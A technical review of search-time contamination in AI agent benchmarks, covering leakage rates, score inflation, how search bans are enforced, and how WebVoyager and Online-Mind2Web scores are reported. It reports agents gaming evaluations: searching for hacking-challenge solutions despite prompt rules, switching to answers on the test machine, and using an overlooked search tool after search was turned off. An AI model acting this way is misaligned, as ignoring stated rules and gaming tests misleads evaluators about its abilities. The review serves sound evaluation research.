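In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) define search-time contamination as retrieving a page that contains clues to an answer because the page derives from the test itself. An encyclopedia article that happens to contain the answer doesn't count, since search agents are meant to find such pages.

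The usual protections against leaked tests don't stop an agent from finding a benchmark's answers through search. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that an agent can look up a benchmark even if it came out after the model's training ended, and that a private test set is safe only until a copy appears online. They also argue that this kind of contamination is specific to each run. The same benchmark can be clean for one agent and contaminated for another, depending on what each retrieved, so its developers can't vouch for scores that other people get on it.

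### Three levels of leakage

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts leaks by how much they reveal. The tests used medical questions, which exam-preparation sites and forums copy widely, and most ran on Tongyi Deep Research, an open-source agent that searches the web and reads pages.

*Benchmark metadata leakage*, the mildest level, occurs when the search results include a URL for the benchmark or for a site that often hosts test questions, whether or not the agent opens it. Wang and colleagues checked the URLs against a list of patterns for benchmark names, dataset-sharing sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, and study sites such as Quizlet.

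*Question-context leakage* means the agent retrieves a page that contains the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer. To detect it, the researchers took the longest stretch of text shared by the page and the question and divided its length by the question's length.

*Explicit answer leakage* means a page gives both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether each page did so. On one benchmark where people had labelled the leaks, it detected 83.3% of them and had no false positives, so the counts of leaked answers are probably a little low.

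| Benchmark | Questions | Any metadata leakage | Explicit answer leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74% | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 30% | 8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 32% | 3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 32% | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), medical subset | 149 | 48% | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 41% | 1% |

The agent often got search results that pointed towards test material, but on most of the benchmarks it seldom retrieved an answer.

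Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE, a set of very hard questions written by experts. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.83%) and its accuracy on the 77 without metadata leakage (20.78%). But these are different sets of questions, and one may be easier. Only three of the 149 questions had an explicit answer leak. The agent got all three right, so those leaks added at most about two percentage points to its accuracy.

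Metadata leakage probably does not explain the rest, because on two of the six benchmarks the agent did worse on questions with metadata leakage than on those without it.

Explicit answers clearly helped. On MedQA, the agent's tentative answer was right 8% of the time just before it retrieved a leaked answer and 90% of the time just after. But the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong, so part of the increase may come from the agent answering for the first time.

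### How much a leak adds to the score

A leaked answer raises the score only if the agent would have failed the question without it. Let $\ell$ be the share of questions with a leak, $a_1$ the agent's accuracy on those questions with the leaked page available, and $a_0$ its accuracy on the same questions without it. The inflation of the whole score is

$$\ell\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

A high leakage rate doesn't always raise scores much. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 MedQA questions, and for 60 of them it visited pages containing both the question and the answer. But it got 97 right with search off and 99 with search on, so search added only two points, including any gain from leaked answers.

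To measure $a_0$, a researcher can block the leaked pages and rerun the affected questions. Han and colleagues at Scale AI did this with three Perplexity search agents on HLE, SimpleQA (short factual questions), and GPQA (difficult science questions). They flagged a question if the agent retrieved a URL containing both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name.

The check flagged 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA questions and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA questions, so the paper's summary figure of about 3% fits HLE best. The check is crude because it misses copies on other sites and, for HLE, looks only for the letters "hle", so it would also flag a Hugging Face dataset about athletes.

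With Hugging Face blocked, accuracy on the flagged questions fell by about 15%. This almost certainly means 15 percentage points, because Han and colleagues plot it as a difference between two accuracies. Sonar Pro, one of the agents, had 84 flagged questions out of 2,500 on HLE. A 15-point drop on those would mean about 13 fewer correct answers, lowering its overall score by about half a percentage point. If the 15% were a relative drop, the effect would be smaller.

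A half-point gain matters only when agents have similar scores, but not every agent gets it. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that they almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Perplexity's agents may therefore have had a small advantage on HLE from their retrieval software.

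In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in some newer agents, apparently on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent browsing. They counted a run as leaked only if its searches or page requests matched a list of patterns and a language model confirmed that the retrieved text closely matched the question. When they filtered web pages and restricted access to local files, the score of one agent, Agents-A1, fell from 63.4% to 58.3%.

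That drop moved Agents-A1 from ahead of Glasseeker-9B, which scored 61.6%, to behind it. The order of the other five agents didn't change. Pang and colleagues built Glasseeker-9B, so they had an interest in the result.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives much lower rates for BrowseComp. After improving its detection software, the company found three more single-agent runs (0.24%) in which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. It marked all three wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The 0.24% is a lower bound because it excludes any runs the earlier software had caught.

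In the multi-agent version, where one agent assigns research to others, the software flagged 11 questions (0.87%). When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right. The higher multi-agent rate isn't comparable to the single-agent rate, because the three single-agent cases leave out any that the company had caught earlier.

| Agent | Questions with a leak | Drop on those questions once blocked | Drop in whole score |
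|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 45.1 points | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 26.9 points | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 11.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Perplexity's agents, HLE | 3.4% | about 15 points | about 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 4.8 points | 0.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 25.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 0.87% | 3 of 11 questions | 0.24 points |

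Every agent in the table still answered some of the affected questions correctly after the block. Marking all of those questions wrong, as Anthropic did for its single-agent runs, can therefore make the score too low. Doing so for the multi-agent version would have lowered its score by 0.87 points, while the new runs lowered it by 0.24.

### Agents with browsers and command lines

All these agents answer questions from searches and page text. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* provides the closest evidence on agents that operate a browser. It used a language model to examine the logs of agents on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks with fixed answers. In eight cases, an agent had found the correct answer in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper on arXiv.

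Agents didn't always use the answers they found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came across the answer to one task in the dataset and continued without using it, and GPT-4.1 saw an answer in an arXiv summary but tried to solve the task itself. Counting leaks can therefore overstate how many successes depended on them.

Hamin and Edelman (2025) examined agent logs from Cybench for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST. Cybench reuses challenges from past hacking competitions, in which the solver has to find a secret string. Competitors often publish their solutions afterwards. Hamin and Edelman counted only runs that succeeded because the agent found the string or a walkthrough online, and these made up at least 0.3% of the logs.

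That average covers eleven models, but all four such runs CAISI found came from two of them, three from GPT-5 and one from o3. Those two models were among the newest and most capable of the eleven, so the rate may rise as agents improve, though four cases are too few to establish a trend.

### Searching to confirm what the model remembers

An agent can also score well on a search benchmark without a leak if it already knows the answer and searches only to check it. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by taking away all the agents' tools. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. Pang and colleagues report up to 28% for GPT-5.5 in a similar test.

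Fan and colleagues then let six models search a fixed collection of documents after removing every document that supported the right answer. On average, the models answered 26.1% of the questions correctly without tools and 6.2% with this search, again counting the best of four attempts. The researchers conclude that the agents had been relying on search to confirm their own guesses. But a model that drops a guess because it finds no support may be acting sensibly, so the low score doesn't prove that it searches badly.

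The agents' queries are more direct evidence. In more than half of them, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. Even when an agent retrieved a document that supported the answer, it used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

To make memory less useful, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts published in the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 13.8 to 35.8 points below their BrowseComp scores. People solved about 30% of the questions on both benchmarks, so the new questions don't seem to be much harder to research.

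The ranking of the models also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the 11 but came sixth on the new questions. Some of the difference between models on BrowseComp therefore probably came from what they already knew.

This isn't search-time contamination, because no page reveals the test, and a ban on search wouldn't fix it. But the new benchmark is on Hugging Face, so an agent with unrestricted search might find its questions there.

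### How far this applies to web navigation

Most tasks on navigation benchmarks have no fixed answer to leak. Only about 22% of WebVoyager's tasks, roughly 140, have one. On Online-Mind2Web, a copied answer shouldn't help, because WebJudge doesn't use final answers in its grading.

The table above allows a rough estimate for WebVoyager. If its fixed-answer tasks leaked as often as HLE questions did for Perplexity's agents, and the agent gained as much from each leak, the effect on the whole score would be

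$$0.22 \times 0.034 \times 15 \approx 0.1 \text{ points}$$

This is less than one task. The figures for Agents-A1, the worst case in the table, give about 1.1 points, or seven tasks. A web agent might meet leaks more or less often than these search agents did, but both estimates are far smaller than the 51% of sampled WebVoyager tasks that Xue and colleagues' search-only agent solved. Leaked answers are a much weaker reason to ban search on a navigation benchmark than the ease of finding ordinary pages that answer the task.

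A leaked page address could matter more than a leaked answer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, whose tests included Online-Mind2Web, published all its agents' logs on Hugging Face. A log can contain the address of a results page with the right filters already set. An agent that found the address could open the page directly, and the screenshot given to WebJudge would show the correct filters even though the agent had never set them.

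Nobody appears to have reported a case of this, but the team looked for shortcuts in AssistantBench and not in Online-Mind2Web, so it wouldn't have found one there.

### Blocking known sites or banning search

Blocking known sources of answers leaves an agent free to search for everything else, which matters most on benchmarks where search is part of the test. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, search roughly tripled the HLE score of Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a modest part of that gain, so a total ban would have removed far more than the known leaks.

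Some of the remaining gain may also have come from leaks, because a blocklist covers only the sources its creators know about. HLE's developers require users to request access on Hugging Face, but other people had uploaded open copies. Some had removed the marker text meant to help AI developers keep the questions out of training data. When Han and colleagues limited search to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. The excluded pages may have included copies of the questions, or just useful new information.

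Limiting search to a few trusted sources can also fail to prevent leaks. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions that Wang and colleagues tested. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts.

Blocklists are especially awkward for WebVoyager. Pang and colleagues block GitHub repositories and Hugging Face dataset pages, but both sites are among the 15 that WebVoyager names. An evaluator would have to block only the pages on those sites that mention the benchmark.

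Banning search engines helps even against copies of the answers that nobody has listed, because the agent loses its usual way of finding them. A navigation benchmark that already bans search to keep agents on the named site gets this protection without adding a rule. The protection is incomplete because an agent can still reach a dataset without a search engine. In one of CAISI's logs, GPT-5 downloaded a published solution with a command-line tool, which a rule about browser searches might not cover.

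A ban stated only in the prompt is even weaker, because the agent may ignore it. Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a control against contamination. They mainly recommend cutting the agent off from the network, which isn't possible in a benchmark that uses live websites.

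## How the restriction is enforced and reported

A search restriction makes conditions equal only if all agents follow it, so the method of enforcement matters. Every method lets some violations through, and most also block actions an agent may have good reason to take.

| Method | What it stops | What it misses | Legitimate behaviour it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start URL | Runs that begin on Google or another site | Everything after the first page | None |
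| Instruction in the prompt | Searches by agents that obey | Agents that ignore or forget it | Tasks set on a search engine, unless the wording exempts them |
| Removing the search tool | Searches through that tool | Google opened in the browser, or a second search tool | Looking up a fact that the task takes for granted |
| Domain pinning | Visits to other domains | Search on the same domain, or tools outside the browser | Logins, payments and documents on other domains |
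| Failing tasks done elsewhere | Credit for work on another site | Search used to find a page on the named site | Using another source when the named site is down |
| Auditing trajectories | Credit for any violation in the record | Anything the record leaves out | None, if the reviewer can make exceptions |

### How well agents obey a prompt

A start URL controls only the first page an agent visits. Pilo, for example, started on Allrecipes and finished on a food blog. A prompt can ban Google for the whole run, but it works only if the agent follows it, and nobody appears to have published how often web agents do.

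The best figures come from hacking challenges. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 challenges from Cybench, the benchmark whose logs CAISI had searched for copied solutions. Each agent had a command line and tools for searching the web and reading pages, and it attempted every challenge once under each of three prompts. One prompt had no rule about shortcuts. The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to "search the internet for the flag or solution" (the flag is the secret string that proves success). The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

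| | No rule | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Searched the web for a solution | 161 (32%) | 76 (16%) | 25 (5%) |
| Tried any forbidden shortcut | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved a shortcut | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |

The standard column has fewer runs because the researchers left out Grok 4.20, which gave up almost at once under that prompt.

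A plain instruction halved the searching, and a threat cut it to one run in 20. Under the severe prompt, though, Grok 4.20 still tried a shortcut on 10 of the 23 challenges, while six models never tried one. If web agents vary this much, a ban in the prompt restricts some of them far more than others.

Some agents also switched to another shortcut, looking for the answer on the test machine itself. The number of runs where this happened went from 15 with no rule to 29 and then 20. Seven models did so for the first time under the severe prompt. A web agent barred from Google might similarly follow a link to another site or guess a web address.

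Under the prompt with no rule, models used shortcuts in 78 passing runs, or 15% of all runs. But the severe prompt lowered the overall pass rate by only five points, from 41.5% to 36.6%, which suggests that models could solve many of these challenges without the shortcut.

These rates may not carry over to web navigation. The rule banned searching for solutions but let agents look up general techniques. Searching Google for a recipe is less obviously wrong than searching for a flag, so web agents might break a search restriction more readily. Each model also ran only once per prompt, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that luck alone could change the number of challenges a model passed by about four.

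### Search that stayed on after someone turned it off

Removing the search tool doesn't depend on the agent following instructions, but the developer has to find every tool that can search. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on visual puzzles, mazes and command-line tasks. He turned off web search in Codex's settings and ran each agent in a container that could connect only to the addresses needed for the language model, but he missed one tool that could search.

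The agents could still search the web because Codex also connects to a server that offers extra apps, and one of that server's tools was a web search. The setting didn't cover that tool, and the network block didn't stop it, presumably because the search ran on the model provider's servers, which the agent had to be able to reach.

Rodionov found attempted calls to the tool in the logs of 15 of 8,424 runs, or 0.18%. He then switched off the apps and threw out every block (one agent's complete pass through a set of tasks) that contained an attempt, even if the search had failed. The five affected blocks held 415 runs, about 5% of the study, and he couldn't afford to repeat them.

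If agents search mainly when they are stuck, deleting only those 15 runs would remove hard tasks and raise the average. Rodionov makes a similar argument for repeating whole blocks after technical failures.

The 0.18% comes from tasks that mostly gave agents little reason to search, and an agent facing Pilo's holding page would have much more. Agents on a web benchmark can also search with the browser itself, as Llama 4 did by typing queries on Google's own page.

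### Keeping the agent on one domain

Domain pinning uses software to check each address the agent's browser tries to open and refuse any that aren't on the named site's domain. This would have stopped both Pilo's move to a food blog and GLM-5's move from Zillow to viewit.ca, even though only Pilo used search.

But many websites use more than one domain. A "sign in with Google" button opens a page on Google's domain, and a shop may send customers to a separate payment company. Employers often take job applications through another firm's site. For Online-Mind2Web, a developer would have to find such exceptions for 136 sites and keep the list up to date. Each missed exception would cause a failure that looks like the agent's fault.

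Google's own sites are especially hard to restrict. In one Emergence WebVoyager task, the agent has to find a locksmith on Google Maps, whose web address begins with google.com. Blocking google.com makes the task impossible, but allowing it also lets the agent use Google Search, so the software has to filter by full address instead of by domain. Pinning can't apply at all to tasks like the one about Adobe's earnings, which starts on a search engine and needs a document from another site.

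A block inside the browser can also miss requests that don't go through the browser. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Browser Use's chief executive, Müller, writes that browser agents now write code and call other services directly. If an agent fetches a page with a Python script, the page may never appear in the browser. A block on the whole network would catch that request, but it wouldn't have caught Rodionov's search tool.

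The block on search engines in Mostafa and Saha's SuperBrowser has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover the agent's separate search component.

### Checking the runs afterwards

A developer can instead let the agent visit any site and check the run afterward, as Akkil and colleagues do. Their reviewers use written criteria for each task and agreed with each other 95.9% of the time. Their site rule allows logins and payments on other domains because it only restricts where the agent completes the task.

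The reviewer needs the whole trajectory, because an agent could find its recipe on a blog and then open Allrecipes for the last screenshot. A program that only compared the final address with the named site would miss this. It might also reject good runs that end on a company's regional domain. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) reports that the rule-based checks in common web benchmarks tend to understate success, which is a reason for a person to review the runs such a program rejects.

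Auditing every action is more thorough but harder. Kouremetis and colleagues first had a language model read each record, but it missed shortcuts in records of more than 100 messages, and the average record had about 111. They then added a program that searched for suspicious text, such as the name of a hacking competition in a search query. The program flagged many innocent actions, so the language model reviewed the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained unresolved.

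Web benchmarks should be easier to audit, since a program can list every visit to a search engine and a person then only has to check those runs. But an audit depends on what was recorded, and a log of screenshots might not show a page that the agent's code fetched in the background.

### WebVoyager's published scores

Akkil and colleagues collected eleven published WebVoyager results and looked for how each developer had obtained them:

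| Agent | Tasks | Judge | CAPTCHA or block | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 643 | People and automatic | Unknown | 57% |
| Wilbur | 643 | Automatic, 1 screenshot | Failure | 53% |
| Agent-E | 643 | People | Failure | 73.2% |
| Agent-E, with self-checking | 643 | People | Failure | 81.2% |
| Runner H | Unknown | Automatic, 5 screenshots | Unknown | 67% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Automatic; people recheck failures | Unknown | 89% |
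| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Automatic | Unknown | 85.8% |
| Convergence | 640 | Automatic, then people check all | Unknown | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown number removed | People, 3 per task | Unknown | 83.5% |
| Project Mariner, tree search | Unknown number removed | People, 3 per task | Unknown | 90.5% |
| Operator | Unknown number removed | Unknown | Unknown | 87% |

Their table has no column for search. The original benchmark allows it, so any of these agents may have used it unless the developer reports otherwise.

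Removing tasks can change how agents rank. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. The agent completed 89% of the remaining 588 tasks, or about 523. If it had failed all 55 dropped tasks, it would have scored 81% on the full benchmark, level with Convergence and the better version of Agent-E. Skyvern's developers dropped only eight tasks but made others easier. For example, they changed a task that asked for a five-star cookie recipe to ask for one with at least 4.5 stars.

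Browser Use's judging also raised its score. People rechecked the runs that the automatic judge had marked as failures or unknown, but not the ones it had passed. If the judge wrongly passed 30 runs and wrongly failed another 30, the errors would cancel out. Correcting only the wrong failures would leave the score 30 tasks, or about five points, too high.

The two Agent-E results are the most comparable pair in the table. Both evaluations used all 643 tasks, had one human judge per task, treated CAPTCHAs the same way and ran in India. The eight-point difference is therefore reasonable evidence that self-checking helped, although the sites and the tasks' dates may have changed between the two evaluations. The two Project Mariner results are also plausibly comparable, if Google removed the same tasks both times.

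### Online-Mind2Web scores in 2025 and 2026

*Online Mind2Web*, the results page for the 2025 *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tests, lists 22 combinations of agent and model, with scores from 18.33% to 42.33%. Most of the newest scores are more than twice as high. The table compares the best 2025 result with 2026 scores from Careerflow, Müller and Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026).

| Agent | Score | Judge | Search rule stated | What is public |
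|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct with GPT-5, 2025 | 42.33% | Not named on the results page | None on the results page | Full records of the runs |
| Handoff | 97.67% | People | Start on the named site | Verdicts for leaderboard entries |
| Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | People | Start on the named site | Verdicts for leaderboard entries |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own, run on Claude | None | Final answers and verdicts |
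| GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No task-level results |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 90.2% | Not named; Yutori followed the official guidelines | Start on the named site | Score only |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Browserbase's own automatic judge | None given with the score | Score only |

The leaderboard's general instruction, "Start on the named site", does not rule out later searches. None of the pages gives the number of tasks an agent finished on another site.

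Browser Use Cloud passed 291 of 300 tasks, according to its repository's description, *online mind2web*. The judge's instructions begin with "Outcome over journey" and contain no rule about which site the agent must use. An agent asked for boys' pajamas could apparently pass with a pair from any shop. Under WebJudge, the same run would probably fail unless the agent had set the price filter.

Müller had a fair reason for replacing WebJudge, since screenshots can't confirm data that an agent extracts with code. Browser Use's judge should accept specific details only if the record of actions supports them, but the result files contain the final answer and no list of actions, so an outsider can't use them to count the tasks finished on other websites.

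Even scores from the same evaluator may not cover identical tasks. Handoff failed seven medium tasks and no others, and its listed rate for medium tasks is 95.04%. Seven failures give that rate only if there were 141 medium tasks, but the original benchmark had 143. Navigator n1.5's 96.1% on hard tasks doesn't fit the original 74 hard tasks either. Somebody has probably replaced or regraded a few tasks since 2025.

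Tables that collect scores from elsewhere add errors. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* gives an agent called ABP 90.53%, while Müller gives it 86%. Both figures are consistent with 258 successes, divided by 285 tasks for the first and by all 300 for the second. Müller also lists 81% as TinyFish's overall score, but TinyFish's *OpenAI Operator scores 43% on hard web tasks. We scored 81%* reports that figure for hard tasks only, and Steel.dev gives 90.0% overall. Careerflow's figures for ACT-2 match Steel.dev's figures for the older ACT-1 at every difficulty, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

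Mostafa and Saha report that SuperBrowser completed 89.47% of 66 hard tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 66 gives that percentage. It matches 51 out of 57, so they may have left out nine tasks or made a mistake.

In *Online Mind2Web*, Jain (2026) describes the benchmark of that name as the one "no one else can beat". Careerflow, which reviewed the runs of Jain's agent, Blink, says that Blink's reported score is 100% at every difficulty, the highest claimed. Careerflow's own table of results doesn't include Blink. Browser Use's repository describes two of the tasks, making a frog meme and solving a chess puzzle, as impossible for any browser agent. If Blink did complete both, that description applies only to Browser Use's own agent.

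### Which scores can be compared

Handoff and Navigator n1.5 have the most comparable of the newest scores, because both went through Careerflow's human review, apparently on the same revised tasks. But their scores differ by only one task, which is too little to show which is better.

The 2025 leaderboard has a more informative comparison. According to its page on *SeeAct*, SeeAct scored 42.33% with GPT-5 and Browser Use scored 32.00% with the same model, a gap of 31 tasks. The same team ran both. The results page doesn't show whether the team removed Browser Use's command for searching Google, but someone could check this in the published records.

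None of the agents Pham-Dinh and colleagues compared had the search tool, so there is no doubt about whether any of them used it. Adding their trained skills and a planner to a small model raised its success rate by 16.1 points on Online-Mind2Web and 20.0 on WebVoyager. Neither figure shows how the agent would rank against one from another laboratory.

Comparisons between a human-judged score and an automatic one are much weaker. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) gives both kinds for several agents:

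| Agent | Human judges | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Gemini scores nearly eight points higher than Operator with human judges but one point lower with WebJudge. Claude 4.5 ranks last on one measure and second on the other, although its two scores also came from different evaluations.

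For the same reason, nobody can rank Browser Use Cloud's 97%, Navigator's 97.3% and GPT-5.4's 92.8% against one another. Yutori's own first evaluation of Navigator n1.5 gave 94.5%, so changing the evaluator moved that score by about three points, more than the gap between the top three agents.

Agents have clearly become much better at these tasks since 2025, even if the order at the top is unknown. Differences in judges and search rules are too small to explain the rise in scores. GPT-5 in SeeAct scored 42.33% and GPT-5.4 scored 92.8%, a gap of 50 points. The largest gap between judges in Yutori's figures is 14 points, and search alone solved about 23% of the benchmark, which adds up to only about 37 points. Navigator also rose from 78.7% in November 2025 to 97.3% in July 2026, with human judges both times, though the judges came from different companies.

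### What a report should give

Akkil and colleagues recommend publishing videos or step-by-step screenshots along with the success rate and the time each task took. To make the effect of search visible as well, a developer should also report:

- the exact search rule, how the developer enforced it, and every tool that could search, including any from the model's provider;
- the version of the tasks, with a list of those removed or reworded, and the score with removed tasks counted as failures;
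- the judge, its instructions, and whether people rechecked passes as well as failures;
- the location, dates, step limit, number of runs, and treatment of CAPTCHAs and repeat attempts;
- the success rate with search allowed and with search forbidden, on the same tasks;
- the share of tasks in which the agent used a general search engine, and the share it finished off the named site, with the success rate for each group.

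The shares in the last item are useful even when the developer tests only with search allowed. Let $u$ be the share of tasks in which the agent searched or left the named site, and let $S_0$ be the share of all tasks that it completed without doing either. Forbidding both would leave the $S_0$ tasks unchanged, apart from luck. Of the remaining $u$, the agent might complete none or all. Its restricted success rate $n$ must therefore satisfy

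$$S_0 \le n \le S_0 + u$$

Suppose an agent completes 292 of 300 tasks, and used a search engine or left the site in six of its successes and none of its failures. Its success rate under the restriction is between 95.3% and 97.3%, so running it again with the restriction enforced would add little. If it had used a search engine or left the site in half of the tasks, the range would be 50 points wide, and only a restricted run could narrow it.

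Testing both with and without search engines may cost less than the earlier estimate of $1,000 to $9,500 for three runs in each condition. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team warned in October 2026 that a counting error had doubled the listed costs of some models, and it has not yet corrected them. Careerflow charges $3,500 to review the first 300 trajectories and $10 for each one after that, so reviewing one full run in each condition would cost about $6,500. Its reviewers already look through every trajectory, so they could also note where the agent finished each task.
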